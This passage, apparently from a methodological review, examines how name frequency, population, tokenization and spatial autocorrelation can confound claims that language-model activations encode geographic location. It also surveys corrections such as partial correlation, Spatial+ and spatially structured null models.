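Population and name count correlated at 0.52 across countries. Godey and colleagues concluded that demographics seem to influence the training text but not the accuracy of the models' representations.

None of these correlations adjusts for the others, so the lack of correlation with population could be the result of two effects cancelling out. Within a country, larger towns may well be easier to locate. But the page-view filter keeps small places mainly in English-speaking countries, where errors are likely to be low, so small places in the pooled data also tend to have good coverage. The paper also does not mention taking logarithms of population, and a correlation on raw populations depends heavily on a few megacities.

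An ordinary significance test overstates the evidence for the link with country names because it treats places as independent. Every place in a country has the same country-name count, so thousands of places supply only one value per country, and neighbouring countries have similar counts and similar errors.

Name frequency may not be needed to explain the link with latitude. A linear probe's predictions shrink towards the average of its training places. In ordinary regression, a place's predicted distance from that average is, on average, its true distance multiplied by R². If the average latitude is 35° north and R² is 0.5, a place at 35° south is predicted about 35 degrees too far north, and a place at 50° north only 7.5 degrees too far south. With an R² of 0.9, these errors shrink to 7 and 1.5 degrees. Southern places would be predicted less accurately because most of the sample is northern,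 and this disadvantage would fade as models improve, which is the pattern Godey and colleagues found.

Studies that test models' answers instead of probing their representations do not always find a gap between regions. In *Around the World in 24 Hours*, Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025) asked eight models what time it was in 289 cities. They found no clear relation between accuracy and region, income or population density, unlike earlier work on geographic knowledge. Accuracy was higher for names with low perplexity, meaning names the model readily predicts, probably because they were common in its training data. Llama 3 70B did best on questions about African countries and much worse on those about North America.

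The choice of places may explain part of the difference from earlier work. Holtermann and colleagues took their cities from the database that computers use to set clocks, which names each time zone after a city, as in "Europe/Madrid". These names appear in a lot of software, so models may strongly associate even cities that English prose seldom mentions with their time zones.

Population and wealth are also imperfect proxies for how well a model predicts a region's language. *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* (Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi, 2024) measured how well two families of models predicted English tweets posted near 927 airports, using the same 250 keywords at every location to keep topics comparable. The fit was best for the United States and Britain and worst for South and Southeast Asia, and social, economic and geographic factors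 did not fully explain the difference. Adjusting only for population would not remove this regional pattern.

### Neurons that respond to size or fame

Language models' activations contain information about population. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) trained ridge regressions on Llama 3 8B's activations for 3,142 US counties, keeping each state's counties together in either the training set or the test set. The regressions could estimate both population and statistics such as unemployment, although the model's written answers were at least as accurate for population. Prompts that asked for the statistic worked better than prompts with only the county's name, so part of the signal may appear only when the prompt asks for the statistic.

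Models also distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports sparse-autoencoder features in Google's Gemma 2 models that separate known from unknown entities of several kinds, most clearly in the middle layers. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons, in models including Pythia 1B, that push the output towards or away from overall token frequencies. These are the frequencies of possible next tokens, not of the place name. But the output tends to be closer to them when the model's prediction is uncertain, so these neurons could behave differently after obscure names.

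The Moran's *I* of a neuron that tracks only size depends on how the cities are spread out. For eight places along a road, with urban places valued at 1 and rural ones at 0, *I* is 0.71 if the first four belong to one conurbation and the rest are villages. It falls to −0.24 if only the first and fifth are urban. Gazetteers list many suburbs and districts as separate places, so real data contain many urban clusters like the one in the first case.

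City size could explain two patterns that De Sabbata and colleagues found in Mistral-7B. One is an autoencoder feature for large cities. The other is a layer-15 neuron whose activation is high for East Anglia but low for London, Birmingham, New York and Philadelphia. The low values for large cities in both Britain and the US suggest that the neuron responds at least partly to how urban a place is. East Anglia might then stand out because it is rural rather than because of its location.

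Population and fame are single numbers, and even a correlation of 0.5 between one of them and latitude would give an R² of only 0.25, far below the 0.88 to 0.91 that the Llama-2 probes reach on world data. Researchers could measure the actual contribution by predicting coordinates from log population, log page views and the kind of place, without a language model. This frequency floor, comparable to the spelling floor, would probably be low, which makes population and fame more plausible as explanations for single neurons and features than for whole probes.

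### How frequency changes similarity

Name frequency can also distort the distances between activations, and claims about layout depend on those distances. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) reviews earlier work which found that whether a word is frequent or rare can be predicted from its static embedding, and that the leading principal components of these embeddings appear to encode frequency. A gradient along a leading component may therefore reflect how often places are mentioned.

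In *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) looked for similar effects in BERT, an early language model whose vector for a word changes with the sentence. For each of 500 words, they took the vectors from ten sentences and calculated the radius of the smallest sphere containing them. The radius rose with the logarithm of the word's frequency, with a correlation of 0.63.

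Country names followed the same pattern. Spheres for countries in Africa, Oceania and Central America were about 15% smaller than those for North America. Most of the difference remained when Zhou and colleagues put every name into the same sentences, such as one about wanting to visit the country and try its food. Names with small spheres also had more similar representations. On average, a North American country had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with 5 other countries, compared with 31 for a South American country.

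South America has only about a dozen countries, so most of those 31 must be on other continents. An analyst who looked only within South America would see a tight cluster and might attribute it to geography. The right comparison is with equally rare names elsewhere. If Guyana's representation is closer to Suriname's than to that of a Pacific or African country whose name is about as rare, rarity alone cannot be the reason.

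Tokenization also differs between countries. BERT's vocabulary has whole-word tokens for 46 of the 67 British cities with more than 100,000 people, but for only 2 of the 92 Nigerian ones. Llama-2 and Pythia use other vocabularies, but if those have a similar skew, the last token of a city's name is more often the whole name for British cities and a fragment for Nigerian ones. A probe could pick up this difference at layer 0.

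How often a fact appears in training data may determine whether a linear probe can find it. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 relations, such as that between a country and its largest city. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the subject's activation to the model's answer, then measured how often using the map to edit that activation changed the answer to another subject's. This success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object occurred together in training, and at 0.66 with the frequency of the subject alone. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the success rate was consistently above 0.9 for relations whose subject-object pairs occurred together about 1,000 times or more on average.

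These are averages over whole relations, so they don't give a threshold for a single town. They suggest that when probe error is high in a rarely mentioned region, the model may either lack the location or encode it in a form that a linear probe misses.

### Names that fit several places

A count of how often a place name occurs can include uses that don't refer to the place. Godey and colleagues give the example of Fully, a Swiss town whose name is also an English adverb. They therefore counted only country names, but some of these are ambiguous too. "Georgia" is also a US state, and "Jordan" is also a common personal name. Zhou and colleagues removed both from their list, along with Chad, Mali and Guinea.

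Shared names also produce errors with a geographical pattern. British settlers reused the names of British towns in North America and Australia, so a model given "Perth" without context will probably produce an activation suited to the Australian city. A probe would then place the Scottish Perth some 14,000 kilometres away, even if the model's map is accurate. For the United States dataset, Gurnee and Tegmark removed cities and counties with duplicate names, including 31 counties named Washington, but kept a place if it had at least twice the population of the next largest with that name. This reduces the ambiguity but tilts the sample towards populous places.

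How often a place is mentioned, under any name, matters more than how often a particular name for it appears. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared entity frequency and name frequency as predictors of whether a model answers factual questions correctly. The frequency of an entity's standard name had little association with accuracy once the analysis controlled for the frequency of the entity.

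The method of Merullo and colleagues can approximate, with little work, how often a name refers to a particular place. For the Swiss town of Fully, researchers would count only passages that contain both "Fully" and "Switzerland", which would exclude most uses of the adverb. To separate two Springfields in the same country, they would have to use the state instead of the country. Merullo and colleagues have released a tool for such counts, but it needs access to the training text, so researchers can use it for Pythia or OLMo but not for Llama-2, whose training text Meta has not published.

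### Adjusting for frequency

With usable counts, an analyst can ask whether a neuron still tracks latitude among places of equal frequency. The simplest tool is the partial correlation. If *a* is the activation, *l* the latitude and *f* the logarithm of frequency, it is

$$r_{al \cdot f} = \frac{r_{al} - r_{af}\, r_{lf}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{af}^2)(1 - r_{lf}^2)}} .$$

The numerator subtracts the correlation that would arise if activation and latitude were related only through frequency.

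In an invented example, a neuron's activation has a correlation of 0.4 with latitude, which on its own looks like weak evidence of a map. The activation also has a correlation of 0.8 with name frequency, which has a correlation of 0.5 with latitude because northern places appear in text more often. The numerator of the partial correlation between activation and latitude, controlling for frequency, is 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0. The partial correlation is therefore 0, so frequency accounts for the neuron's entire correlation with latitude.

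| Invented neuron | With latitude | With frequency | Frequency with latitude | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks frequency | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tracks latitude | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Tracks frequency, noisy counts | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

The neuron in the second row tracks latitude and keeps nearly all of its correlation after the adjustment. The third row shows the first neuron again, but the analyst's counts include ambiguous names and have a correlation of only 0.7 with the true frequencies. Both correlations that involve frequency are therefore multiplied by 0.7, and the adjusted correlation is 0.26. With thousands of places this would be highly significant, although the neuron does not track latitude. Poor counts can make an adjustment look successful when it has removed only part of the confounding.

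Population needs to be controlled for as well as name frequency, since a place can be large but seldom mentioned, or tiny but famous. Including log population and log frequency in one regression adjusts for both. Logarithms are important because a straight line fitted to raw counts would mostly reflect London, New York and a few other very large cities.

### Matching, even sampling and local error

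Regression assumes that the effect of frequency has a particular shape, usually a straight line. Matching avoids this assumption by comparing only places with similar populations and name frequencies. For the East Anglian neuron, an analyst could pair each East Anglian village with a village of similar population and frequency in Lancashire or Cornwall. If the neuron's activation is equally high for both, it responds to rural places. If its activation is higher for the East Anglian villages, neither population nor frequency explains the difference. However, matching excludes places without a counterpart, and few Bolivian towns are mentioned as often in an English corpus as a typical English town of the same size.

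Researchers can deal with uneven coverage by sampling a fixed number of places from each part of the world. Stillman and Kruspe (2025), in *Biased Geolocation in LLMs*, generated 20 random points on land in each of 177 countries and asked models to name the country. Llama 3 8B named the correct country for an average of 8.1 of the 20 points overall, 13.3 in Europe and 3.3 in Africa. Sampling in proportion to Wikipedia's coverage would have hidden much of that gap. How often a model named a country, correctly or not, also correlated with the country's population (0.61 for Llama 3 70B).

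Sampling the same number of places from each country still gives Luxembourg as much weight as Russia. Sampling evenly by area requires cells of equal area, which a grid of latitude and longitude does not provide, because a one-degree cell at 60° north covers half the area of one at the equator. The probe should be trained and tested on the even sample, since its predictions shrink towards the average of the training places. Changing the sample also changes the variance of the coordinates, so results from the old and new samples should be compared by error in kilometres rather than by R².

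Sampling places evenly does not settle how large an error must be to matter. Gurnee and Tegmark's proximity error addresses this by measuring the share of other predicted points that lie closer to a place's true location than its own prediction does. Their world test set has about 7,900 places. Suppose the predictions for a town near Boston and a town in Siberia are each 500 kilometres off. If 400 other predicted points lie within 500 kilometres of the first town and 8 within 500 kilometres of the second, the proximity errors are about 0.05 and 0.001.

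Proximity error depends on the density of places in the dataset, not of actual settlements. In a region that English Wikipedia barely covers, a prediction can land in the wrong country and still have a tiny proximity error, because few other predictions fall nearby. Well-covered regions also dominate the average over all places. Researchers could instead divide each error in kilometres by the distance from the place to, say, its tenth-nearest town in a full gazetteer, and average the results by region. The error for a Bolivian town would then be scaled by how closely the towns around it lie together, regardless of how many of them English Wikipedia covers.

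## Spatial confounding between smoothly varying quantities

An activation could encode region labels, spelling, word associations or name frequency instead of a position. Shared smoothness is a more general problem, because rainfall, income, latitude and the values of many neurons all change gradually from place to place.

Smooth spatial variation leads to two separate errors. The first is false confidence, because ordinary significance tests count every place as independent evidence even though neighbouring places provide largely the same information. This calls for a stricter test. The second is bias, because an activation that varies with latitude will also seem to vary with anything related to latitude, such as rainfall or wealth. Correcting this bias requires a different regression.

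### How many independent places a dataset holds

Suppose *n* places lie along a line. Rainfall has a correlation of *a* between neighbours, *a*² between places two steps apart, and so on. A neuron's value behaves in the same way with a correlation of *b*, and the two are unrelated. Their correlation *r* across the places will be zero on average, but its variance is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n}\Big(1 + 2\sum_{k \ge 1} (ab)^k\Big) = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+ab}{1-ab} .$$

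For independent places the variance would be 1/*n*. The data are therefore worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

independent places, a number that statisticians call the effective sample size. The product *ab* appears because a chance match between rainfall and the neuron carries over to the next town only if both quantities persist. If either has no spatial pattern, *ab* is 0 and all *n* places count.

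*M-CaStLe* (2026) gives the general formula for effective sample size, *n*/(1 + 2Σρ_k), where ρ_k is the average correlation between observations *k* steps apart. For a correlation between two variables, ρ_k is the product of their separate correlations at that distance. As *Effective Sample Size for Functional Spatial Data* (2026) explains for the average of a single variable, the effective sample size ranges from 1, when all values move together, to *n*, when they are independent. Negative correlations can raise it above *n*.

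| *a* | *b* | What 1,000 places count as | Correlation needed for 5% significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 600 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 379 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 105 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 10 | 0.63 |

The difference matters most when researchers screen thousands of neurons. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons, all unrelated to rainfall, and *a* and *b* are both 0.9. An ordinary test on 1,000 places would treat any correlation above 0.06 as significant, so more than 2,000 neurons would pass instead of the expected 200 or so. Only places from new areas would add much evidence, because adding towns between the existing ones makes neighbours more alike. Doubling the number of towns on the same stretch of road raises the neighbour correlations to about 0.95, and the 2,000 places still count as only about 105 independent ones.

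Real places are spread over a plane, and their correlations rarely fall so neatly. In 1989 Clifford, Richardson and Hémon published a test that estimates the effective sample size from the data. It groups pairs of places by distance, estimates how strongly each variable persists at each distance, and combines the products. Dutilleul revised the variance formula in 1993. In the form that Osorio, Vallejos and Cuevas (2016), in *SpatialPack*, built into free software, it is

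$$\hat\sigma_r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(B\Sigma_x B\Sigma_y)}{\mathrm{tr}(B\Sigma_x)\,\mathrm{tr}(B\Sigma_y)}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = 1 + \frac{1}{\hat\sigma_r^2} ,$$

where Σₓ and Σᵧ contain the covariances between all pairs of places and *B* subtracts averages. On a 32×32 grid where both variables' correlations shrink by a factor of 0.9 with every step along a row or column, this gives about 24 effective places out of 1,024. The correlation needed for significance is then about 0.41, because on a plane each place has many more near neighbours to repeat it. The test assumes that each variable has a constant mean and that its covariance depends only on distance. Neurons whose values jump at national borders do not meet these assumptions, so for them the corrected figure is approximate.

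Correcting for spatial autocorrelation can overturn conclusions from real data. *A General Method for Resampling Autocorrelated Spatial Data* (2024) re-analyses five variables from the social statistics that André-Michel Guerry compiled for France in the 1830s, including literacy, desertion from the army and donations to the clergy. Their Moran's I ranges from 0.42 to 0.72. An ordinary test finds significant correlations in seven of the ten pairs. After the correction, only two remain significant: literacy with commerce, and the number of clergy with donations to them.

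A regression can be overconfident without its estimates being biased in a particular direction. In *Are spatial regressions 'significantly biased'?*, Donegan simulated two autocorrelated variables on a 12×12 grid, with a true regression coefficient of 0.5. Ordinary regression recovered 0.50 on average, but its typical error was 0.038, about 1.5 times the 0.025 the regression reported. The two variables' maps happened to line up in some simulations and clash in others, so the errors cancelled over many repetitions. A researcher with one set of places and one language model has only one draw from this distribution of errors.

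### When the activation follows something else

Bias does not cancel. Suppose a neuron's value *y* depends on rainfall *x* and on some other quantity *z*:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_x x + \beta_z z + \varepsilon .$$

If a researcher leaves *z* out of the regression, the expected coefficient for rainfall becomes

$$E(\hat\beta_x) = \beta_x + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_z}{\sigma_x}\,\beta_z ,$$

where ρ is the correlation between *x* and *z*, and σₓ and σ_z are their standard deviations. The last term is the omitted-variable bias. It vanishes only if *z* has no effect on the neuron or is uncorrelated with rainfall.

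Suppose a neuron follows latitude exactly and ignores rainfall, so that βₓ = 0 and β_z = 1, with all variables scaled to a standard deviation of 1. If rainfall has a correlation of −0.5 with latitude among the chosen places, the regression will give rainfall a coefficient of −0.5, and the researcher may report that the neuron responds to dry climates. If wealth has a correlation of 0.5 with latitude, the same neuron will appear to track wealth. A larger sample only makes the wrong coefficient more precise. Probes have the same weakness, because a probe could predict rainfall with an R² of 0.25 from activations that contain latitude and nothing about rainfall.

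Buckmann and colleagues' regressions, which estimate unemployment and other US county statistics from Llama 3 8B's activations, are open to this objection. Unemployment and income have broad regional patterns, so activations that encode only a county's region would allow a fair guess. Testing on states left out of training does not remove the problem, because a pattern learned from Alabama and Georgia still applies to Mississippi. Their comparison within states with at least 50 counties is a better check. For seven of eight statistics, all except population, the regression ranked counties more accurately than the model's written answers did in most of these states. Differences between states cannot contribute to these rankings, although a gradient within a state as large as Texas can.

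### Adding a smooth surface to the regression

If latitude is the only suspect, the researcher can add it to the regression, since the coordinates of every place are known. But colonial history, religion, farming and the kinds of text written about a region also vary over space, and nobody can list all such causes. Spatial statisticians therefore often add a term that stands in for all of them:

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_x x_i + g(s_i) + \varepsilon_i .$$

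The term *g*, called a spatial random effect, gives each location *s*ᵢ its own adjustment and is constrained so that neighbouring adjustments tend to be similar. Without this constraint, as Paciorek (2010) explains in *The Importance of Scale for Spatial-Confounding Bias*, *g* could absorb the entire contribution of *x*, and the data could not determine βₓ.

Adding the spatial term often changes the coefficient of interest. Clayton, Bernardinelli and Montomoli noticed this in 1993 in data on lung cancer in Sardinia, called it "confounding by location", and welcomed the change as a correction. Reich, Hodges and Zadnik were more worried in 2006. In their data from Slovenia, stomach cancer rates were associated with socio-economic status, but the association disappeared once they added a spatial random effect. The problem became widely known through *Adding Spatially-Correlated Errors Can Mess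 Up the Fixed Effect You Love* (Hodges and Reich, 2010). According to *Re-thinking Spatial Confounding in Spatial Linear Mixed Models* (Khan and Berrett, 2023), the 2006 and 2010 papers were the first to suggest that the spatial term could itself bias a coefficient and exaggerate its uncertainty.

Restricted spatial regression, the remedy of 2006, forces *g* to be uncorrelated with *x*, which returns the coefficient to its value in the ordinary regression. But an omitted cause must be correlated with *x* to bias the coefficient, so the restriction rules out by assumption the bias a researcher would want to correct. The method also understates uncertainty. In 24 simulated datasets in *Spatial confounding and restricted spatial regression*, a software guide, the restricted estimates had a standard deviation of 0.267, but their average reported standard error was 0.074. Later statisticians have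 mostly turned against the method, though *Spatial Confounding*, a review of the field by Pim, Prates and Carvalho (2026), also cites a recent defence.

### Why scale decides whether adjustment works

Paciorek worked out when a spatial random effect *g* reduces bias. If *x* and the omitted *z* vary at the same spatial scale, the bias is still ρ(σ_z/σₓ)β_z, as in a regression without *g*. The model penalizes bends in the surface *g* but not the use of *x*, so the coefficient on *x* absorbs all the variation *x* can explain, including variation due to *z*.

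The coefficient estimate is better if *x* also varies at a finer scale than *z*. A smooth surface can then absorb the broad pattern that the two share, and the local variation in *x* identifies the coefficient. If the unconfounded part of *x* varies at a broader scale than the confounded part, adding *g* can increase the bias.

Paciorek tested this on 205,713 births in eastern Massachusetts, asking whether black carbon, a component of air pollution, lowers birth weight. When Paciorek deliberately left out most of the other variables, especially those related to social and economic status, the estimated effect was −23.0 (95% interval −26.8 to −19.2). Adding even a simple spatial surface moved the estimate towards the much smaller effect found with the full set of variables, because the surface acted as a proxy for the omitted social differences. This worked because pollution also varies over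 shorter distances than the broad social pattern does.

A claim about rainfall can be tested in a similar way. Bergen and Oslo lie at almost the same latitude, but Bergen gets about three times as much rain. If a neuron separates such pairs in many parts of the world, latitude cannot be the reason. National income per head offers no such contrast within a country, because every town has the same value. A surface flexible enough to follow differences between countries would leave no variation in income to test, so a claim about wealth needs figures for counties or towns.

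### Spatial+

Dupont, Wood and Augustin (2020), in *Spatial+*, which appeared in the journal *Biometrics* in 2022, proposed a method that relies on the local variation explicitly. Applied to the rainfall neuron, it has three steps:

1. Fit a smooth surface to rainfall, using only the coordinates of the places.
2. Subtract the surface, which leaves each place's residual *r*ᵢ, the amount by which it is wetter or drier than its surroundings suggest.
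3. Regress the neuron's value on these residuals together with a new smooth surface, and read off the coefficient of *r*ᵢ.

The new surface in step 3 absorbs both the omitted causes and the broad pattern of rainfall. If the surfaces were free to bend, subtracting the first one would make no difference, and the ordinary spatial model and Spatial+ would give identical, unbiased coefficients. But the penalty on bending keeps the surface in the ordinary model from fully absorbing the omitted causes, so the model attributes some of their effect to rainfall. The penalty hardly affects the coefficient of the residuals, because they are nearly uncorrelated with any smooth surface.

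Dupont and colleagues checked this on 100 simulated datasets with a true coefficient of 3. They made the variable of interest almost entirely smooth and correlated it with an omitted cause. Ordinary regression was the most biased, the standard spatial model was still clearly biased, and Spatial+ had negligible bias. They then applied the methods to spruce trees at 186 sites in south-west Germany to study how May temperature and tree age affect foliage loss.

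| Model | Effect of temperature (p-value) | Effect of age |
|---|---|---|
| No spatial term | 0.0042 (0.50) | 0.0025 |
| Spatial term | 0.0149 (0.03) | 0.0024 |
| Spatial+ | 0.0316 (0.007) | 0.0024 |

The estimated effect of temperature, which varies smoothly, grows more than sevenfold from the first model to the last. The effect of age barely changes, since a smooth surface explains only 13% of the variation in age. Adjustment can therefore reveal or remove an association. A neuron that looks unrelated to rainfall in a simple correlation may still track it locally.

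### A dispute over the term

Statisticians disagree about what "spatial confounding" means and how to address it. *A causal inference framework for spatial confounding* (2021) identifies at least four uses of the term. *Evaluating recent methods to overcome spatial confounding* (2022) finds neither a single definition nor a definitive solution. Khan and Berrett trace many of the contradictions to two meanings. In one, the variable of interest overlaps with the spatial term in the analyst's model, regardless of how the data arose. In the other, the variable is correlated with a real but unmeasured cause. A dataset can therefore be confounded under one meaning but not the other. In Khan and Berrett's simulations, ordinary spatial models often performed better than both regressions without a spatial term and methods designed to correct for spatial confounding.

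Donegan objects to much of the recent literature, arguing that Clayton and colleagues recommended spatial models as a cure for confounding and that later papers wrongly cite them as critics of those models. Donegan also ran a version of Spatial+ on the simulated grid data and got an average coefficient of 0.43 instead of 0.5, while a standard spatial regression was unbiased.

This result is weaker evidence about the original method than it seems. The simulation has no omitted cause that is correlated with the variable of interest, so there was no bias to remove. Donegan also replaced the smooth surface in step 3 with an autoregressive error term, in which each place's error depends on its neighbours' errors. This term does not fully absorb the pattern subtracted from the variable. A short calculation with the simulation's settings gives an expected coefficient of about 0.44, so the substitution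 accounts for nearly all of the shortfall.

Pim and colleagues found in real data that conclusions can depend on the choice of method. In data on malaria in the Gambia, vegetation and mosquito net use were significant in ordinary regression and restricted spatial regression, but not in the standard spatial model or Spatial+. For Slovenia, a standard spatial model only moderately weakened the association with socio-economic status, while Spatial+ almost eliminated it, because socio-economic status there varies mostly at a broad scale. An estimate near zero may therefore mean that the association was spurious, or that the adjustment removed most of the variation that could have shown it.

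The causal meaning of spatial confounding is the useful one for language models, because the question is whether an activation depends on rainfall or on something that varies with it. A researcher who finds a rainfall neuron should report the coefficient without a spatial term and with spatial surfaces of varying flexibility, and say how much of the variation in rainfall each surface leaves unexplained.

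### Claims about attributes and claims about location

All of these methods suit attribute claims, which state that activations encode some property of a place, such as its rainfall, income or unemployment. For these claims, location is a nuisance variable that the analyst can adjust for. The claim that a model has a world map is about location itself, so adjusting for location would remove the effect under study.

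Spatial+ shows this most clearly when the variable of interest is latitude. Step 1 fits latitude as a smooth function of the coordinates. Because latitude is one of the coordinates, the fit is perfect, every residual is zero, and step 3 has no variation from which to estimate a coefficient. In the theory of Dupont and colleagues, the variance of the estimated coefficient approaches σ²/(*n*σₓ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise in the neuron's value and σₓ² is the variance of the part of *x* that location does not explain. For latitude, σₓ² is 0, so the variance is infinite however many places the dataset has. Papadogeorgou (2021), in *Discussion of the manuscript*, likewise stresses that Spatial+ works only if the variable is not completely spatial.

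No other spatial adjustment avoids this. Pim and colleagues explain that a variable that depends only on location does not vary at any fixed location, so the data contain no contrast from which to estimate its effect. A stiffer surface would leave some of the variation in latitude, but the analyst's choice of stiffness would then determine the result. Dialect researchers face the same problem. When Nguyen and Eisenstein tested whether the Dutch word *houdoe* is regional, subtracting a smooth surface from its map would have removed the regional pattern they were testing for.

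| Claim | Rival explanation | What to adjust for | Most informative comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations encode rainfall | location and whatever varies with it | coordinates or a smooth surface | nearby places with different rainfall |
| Activations encode location | country, spelling, frequency, word associations | those four, without coordinates | distant places that are alike in all four |

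The controls for a location claim must therefore be non-spatial, meaning that each represents a specific rival explanation and none is a free function of the coordinates. Country is a borderline case because it depends on location, but it is coarse enough that latitude still varies within a country, as it does between Bergen and Tromsø in Norway. This meets Paciorek's condition, since latitude varies at a finer scale than the country label. If the control used very small geographic units instead, it would amount to adjusting for location itself.

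An analyst would first predict latitude from a place's country, the letter counts of its name, its log population and log name frequency, and its static word embedding, then add the activations to the regression and measure how much they improve predictions for places outside the training set. Barenholtz came closest to this by removing country identity and then GloVe associations from Llama-2-7B's activations. Some geographic order within countries remained, but Barenholtz did not control for spelling, population or name frequency, which could explain part of it.

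Even the full regression cannot show what the remaining signal represents. A neuron that tracks climate would also improve the prediction of latitude, and climate is not among the controls. The analyst could add it, but there is no clear point at which to stop adding controls. A model trained only on text must learn where places are from that text, so controlling for every regularity in the text would leave no signal, whether or not the model has a map. Subtracting word associations gives an ambiguous result for the same reason, since the model may have learned its map from them. A positive result supports the claim that activations contain information about location beyond the listed controls, and the strength of that support depends on how complete the list is.

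False confidence, unlike bias, affects both kinds of claim in the same way. It is severe for location claims because no quantity is smoother than latitude. As *a* approaches 1, the effective sample size on a line becomes *n*(1 − *b*)/(1 + *b*). For a neuron with a neighbour correlation of 0.9, 1,000 places count as only about 53 independent ones, and the neuron's correlation with latitude must exceed 0.27 to be significant. This formula applies to one neuron at a time, but a ridge regression can combine thousands of smooth neurons to fit almost any smooth target well, so judging its R² requires simulated comparison data with the same smoothness.

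## Null models that keep the spatial pattern

A spatially structured null is a comparison dataset that keeps the smoothness of the real data but removes the relationship being tested. Neuroscientists, ecologists and economists have several ways to build one, and interpretability researchers have a related tool called a control task.

### Why shuffling is too weak

A permutation test compares the real data with shuffled values, which have no spatial pattern, so it makes almost any two smooth variables look related.

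Brain imaging has the same problem, because neighbouring points on the cortex tend to have similar values. Burt, Helmer and colleagues (2020), in *Generative modeling of brain maps with spatial autocorrelation*, generated random maps as smooth as a real map of brain tissue and correlated them in pairs. The maps were unrelated by construction, but an ordinary test found a significant correlation in 91% of the pairs.

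They also re-examined one of their own findings. Across 180 brain regions, the main pattern of gene expression correlated at −0.43 with distance from the primary visual area, with an ordinary p-value of 2.3 × 10⁻⁹. When they tested the correlation against random maps of equal smoothness, the p-value was 0.25. Distance from a fixed point depends only on position, as latitude does, so a neuron's correlation with latitude could lose its significance in the same way.

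### Rotating, simulating and flipping

The spin test, which Alexander-Bloch and colleagues described in 2018, rotates one brain map relative to another while keeping its spatial pattern. The researcher projects the cortex onto a sphere, turns the sphere by a random angle and gives each original point the value of the nearest rotated point. The researcher repeats this many times and counts how often the rotated map correlates with the second map at least as strongly as the original did.

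Bazinet, Liu and Misic (2025), in *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps*, found that the spin test has the correct false-positive rate of 5% for maps on a true sphere, however smooth they are. On the folded cortex, the rate rises with smoothness because the projection distorts distances. The Earth is close enough to a sphere to avoid this problem, but large areas of it have no towns, so a rotation that moves Europe into the South Pacific leaves thousands of values with no towns to be assigned to.

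Burt and colleagues instead simulate new maps, using a method from geostatistics. They measure smoothness with the variogram, which is half the average squared difference between places a distance *h* apart:

$$\gamma(h) = \frac{1}{2N(h)} \sum_{d_{ij} \approx h} (x_i - x_j)^2 ,$$

where *N*(*h*) is the number of such pairs. For four towns along a road with the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, it is 0.5 for adjacent towns, 2 for towns two steps apart and 4.5 for the two ends. The simulation has four steps:

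1. Shuffle the values among the places.
2. Replace each value with a weighted average over its *k* nearest places, giving closer places more weight.
3. Rescale the result and add noise, so that its variogram fits the original one as well as possible.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for other values of *k*, and keep the best fit.

The method assumes that values are normally distributed and that their spatial behaviour is the same everywhere, so neurons whose values jump at national borders again violate its assumptions. The fit also uses only the shortest quarter of the distances between places, so it can miss patterns that span the whole map.

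Wagner and Dray's *Generating spatially constrained null models for irregularly spaced data* (2015) introduced Moran spectral randomization, which works for places scattered unevenly. It splits a map into a sum of fixed patterns *v*ₖ, which range from broad gradients to rapid alternation between neighbours. These are the eigenvectors of the table of neighbour weights after the subtraction of averages. If *c*ₖ is the amount of pattern *k* in the map and λₖ its eigenvalue, then

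$$I = \frac{n}{W} \cdot \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k c_k^2}{\sum_k c_k^2} .$$

Moran's *I* depends only on the squares of the amounts *c*ₖ, so flipping the sign of any of them produces a new map with exactly the same *I*. The documentation for Dray and Wagner's software, *msr*, also describes a version that mixes the patterns in pairs and preserves *I* only approximately.

The values for the four towns, 1, 2, 3 and 4, combine a broad pattern and an alternating one. Reversing the sign of the alternating pattern gives about 1.4, 1.4, 3.6 and 3.6. Moran's *I* stays at 0.33, but the values now form two flat blocks instead of a steady gradient.

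### False-positive rates

Researchers check such methods by simulating pairs of unrelated smooth maps and counting how often each method finds a significant correlation. The correct rate at the usual threshold is 5%. NiSpace's *Null map performance*, a software benchmark from 2026, reports rates of 60% to 70% for plain shuffling when the simulated maps are as smooth as real brain maps. Dividing the brain into 400 regions instead of 70 does not help, since the maps contain only about ten independent values either way. Moran randomization stayed at or near 5% for maps with this smoothness but did worse on smoother ones.

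The benchmark follows a 2021 comparison by Markello and Misic, who found that methods designed to preserve smoothness still produced too many false positives. Koussis, Pang and colleagues (2025) report in *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation* that the comparison showed false positive rates 2 to 10 times too high for the spin test and for Burt and colleagues' method on very smooth maps. They then ran their own simulations, which included a new method, eigenstrapping, that splits a map into waves and randomly mixes those of similar wavelength.

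| Method | False positives, smooth maps | False positives, very smooth maps |
|---|---|---|
| Spin test | 7.4% | 12.3% |
| Burt and colleagues' simulation | 29.2% | 36.3% |
| Eigenstrapping | 5.0% | 5.2% |

Koussis and colleagues, who invented eigenstrapping, ran this comparison and chose the number of waves by a rule based on the smoothness of the maps. Even so, their results give reason not to trust a null merely because it looks as smooth as the data. They found that simulations by Burt and colleagues' method were too rough at long distances, which makes chance correlations look rarer than they are. A researcher who tests neurons should first run the chosen method on simulated neurons with the same smoothness and places.

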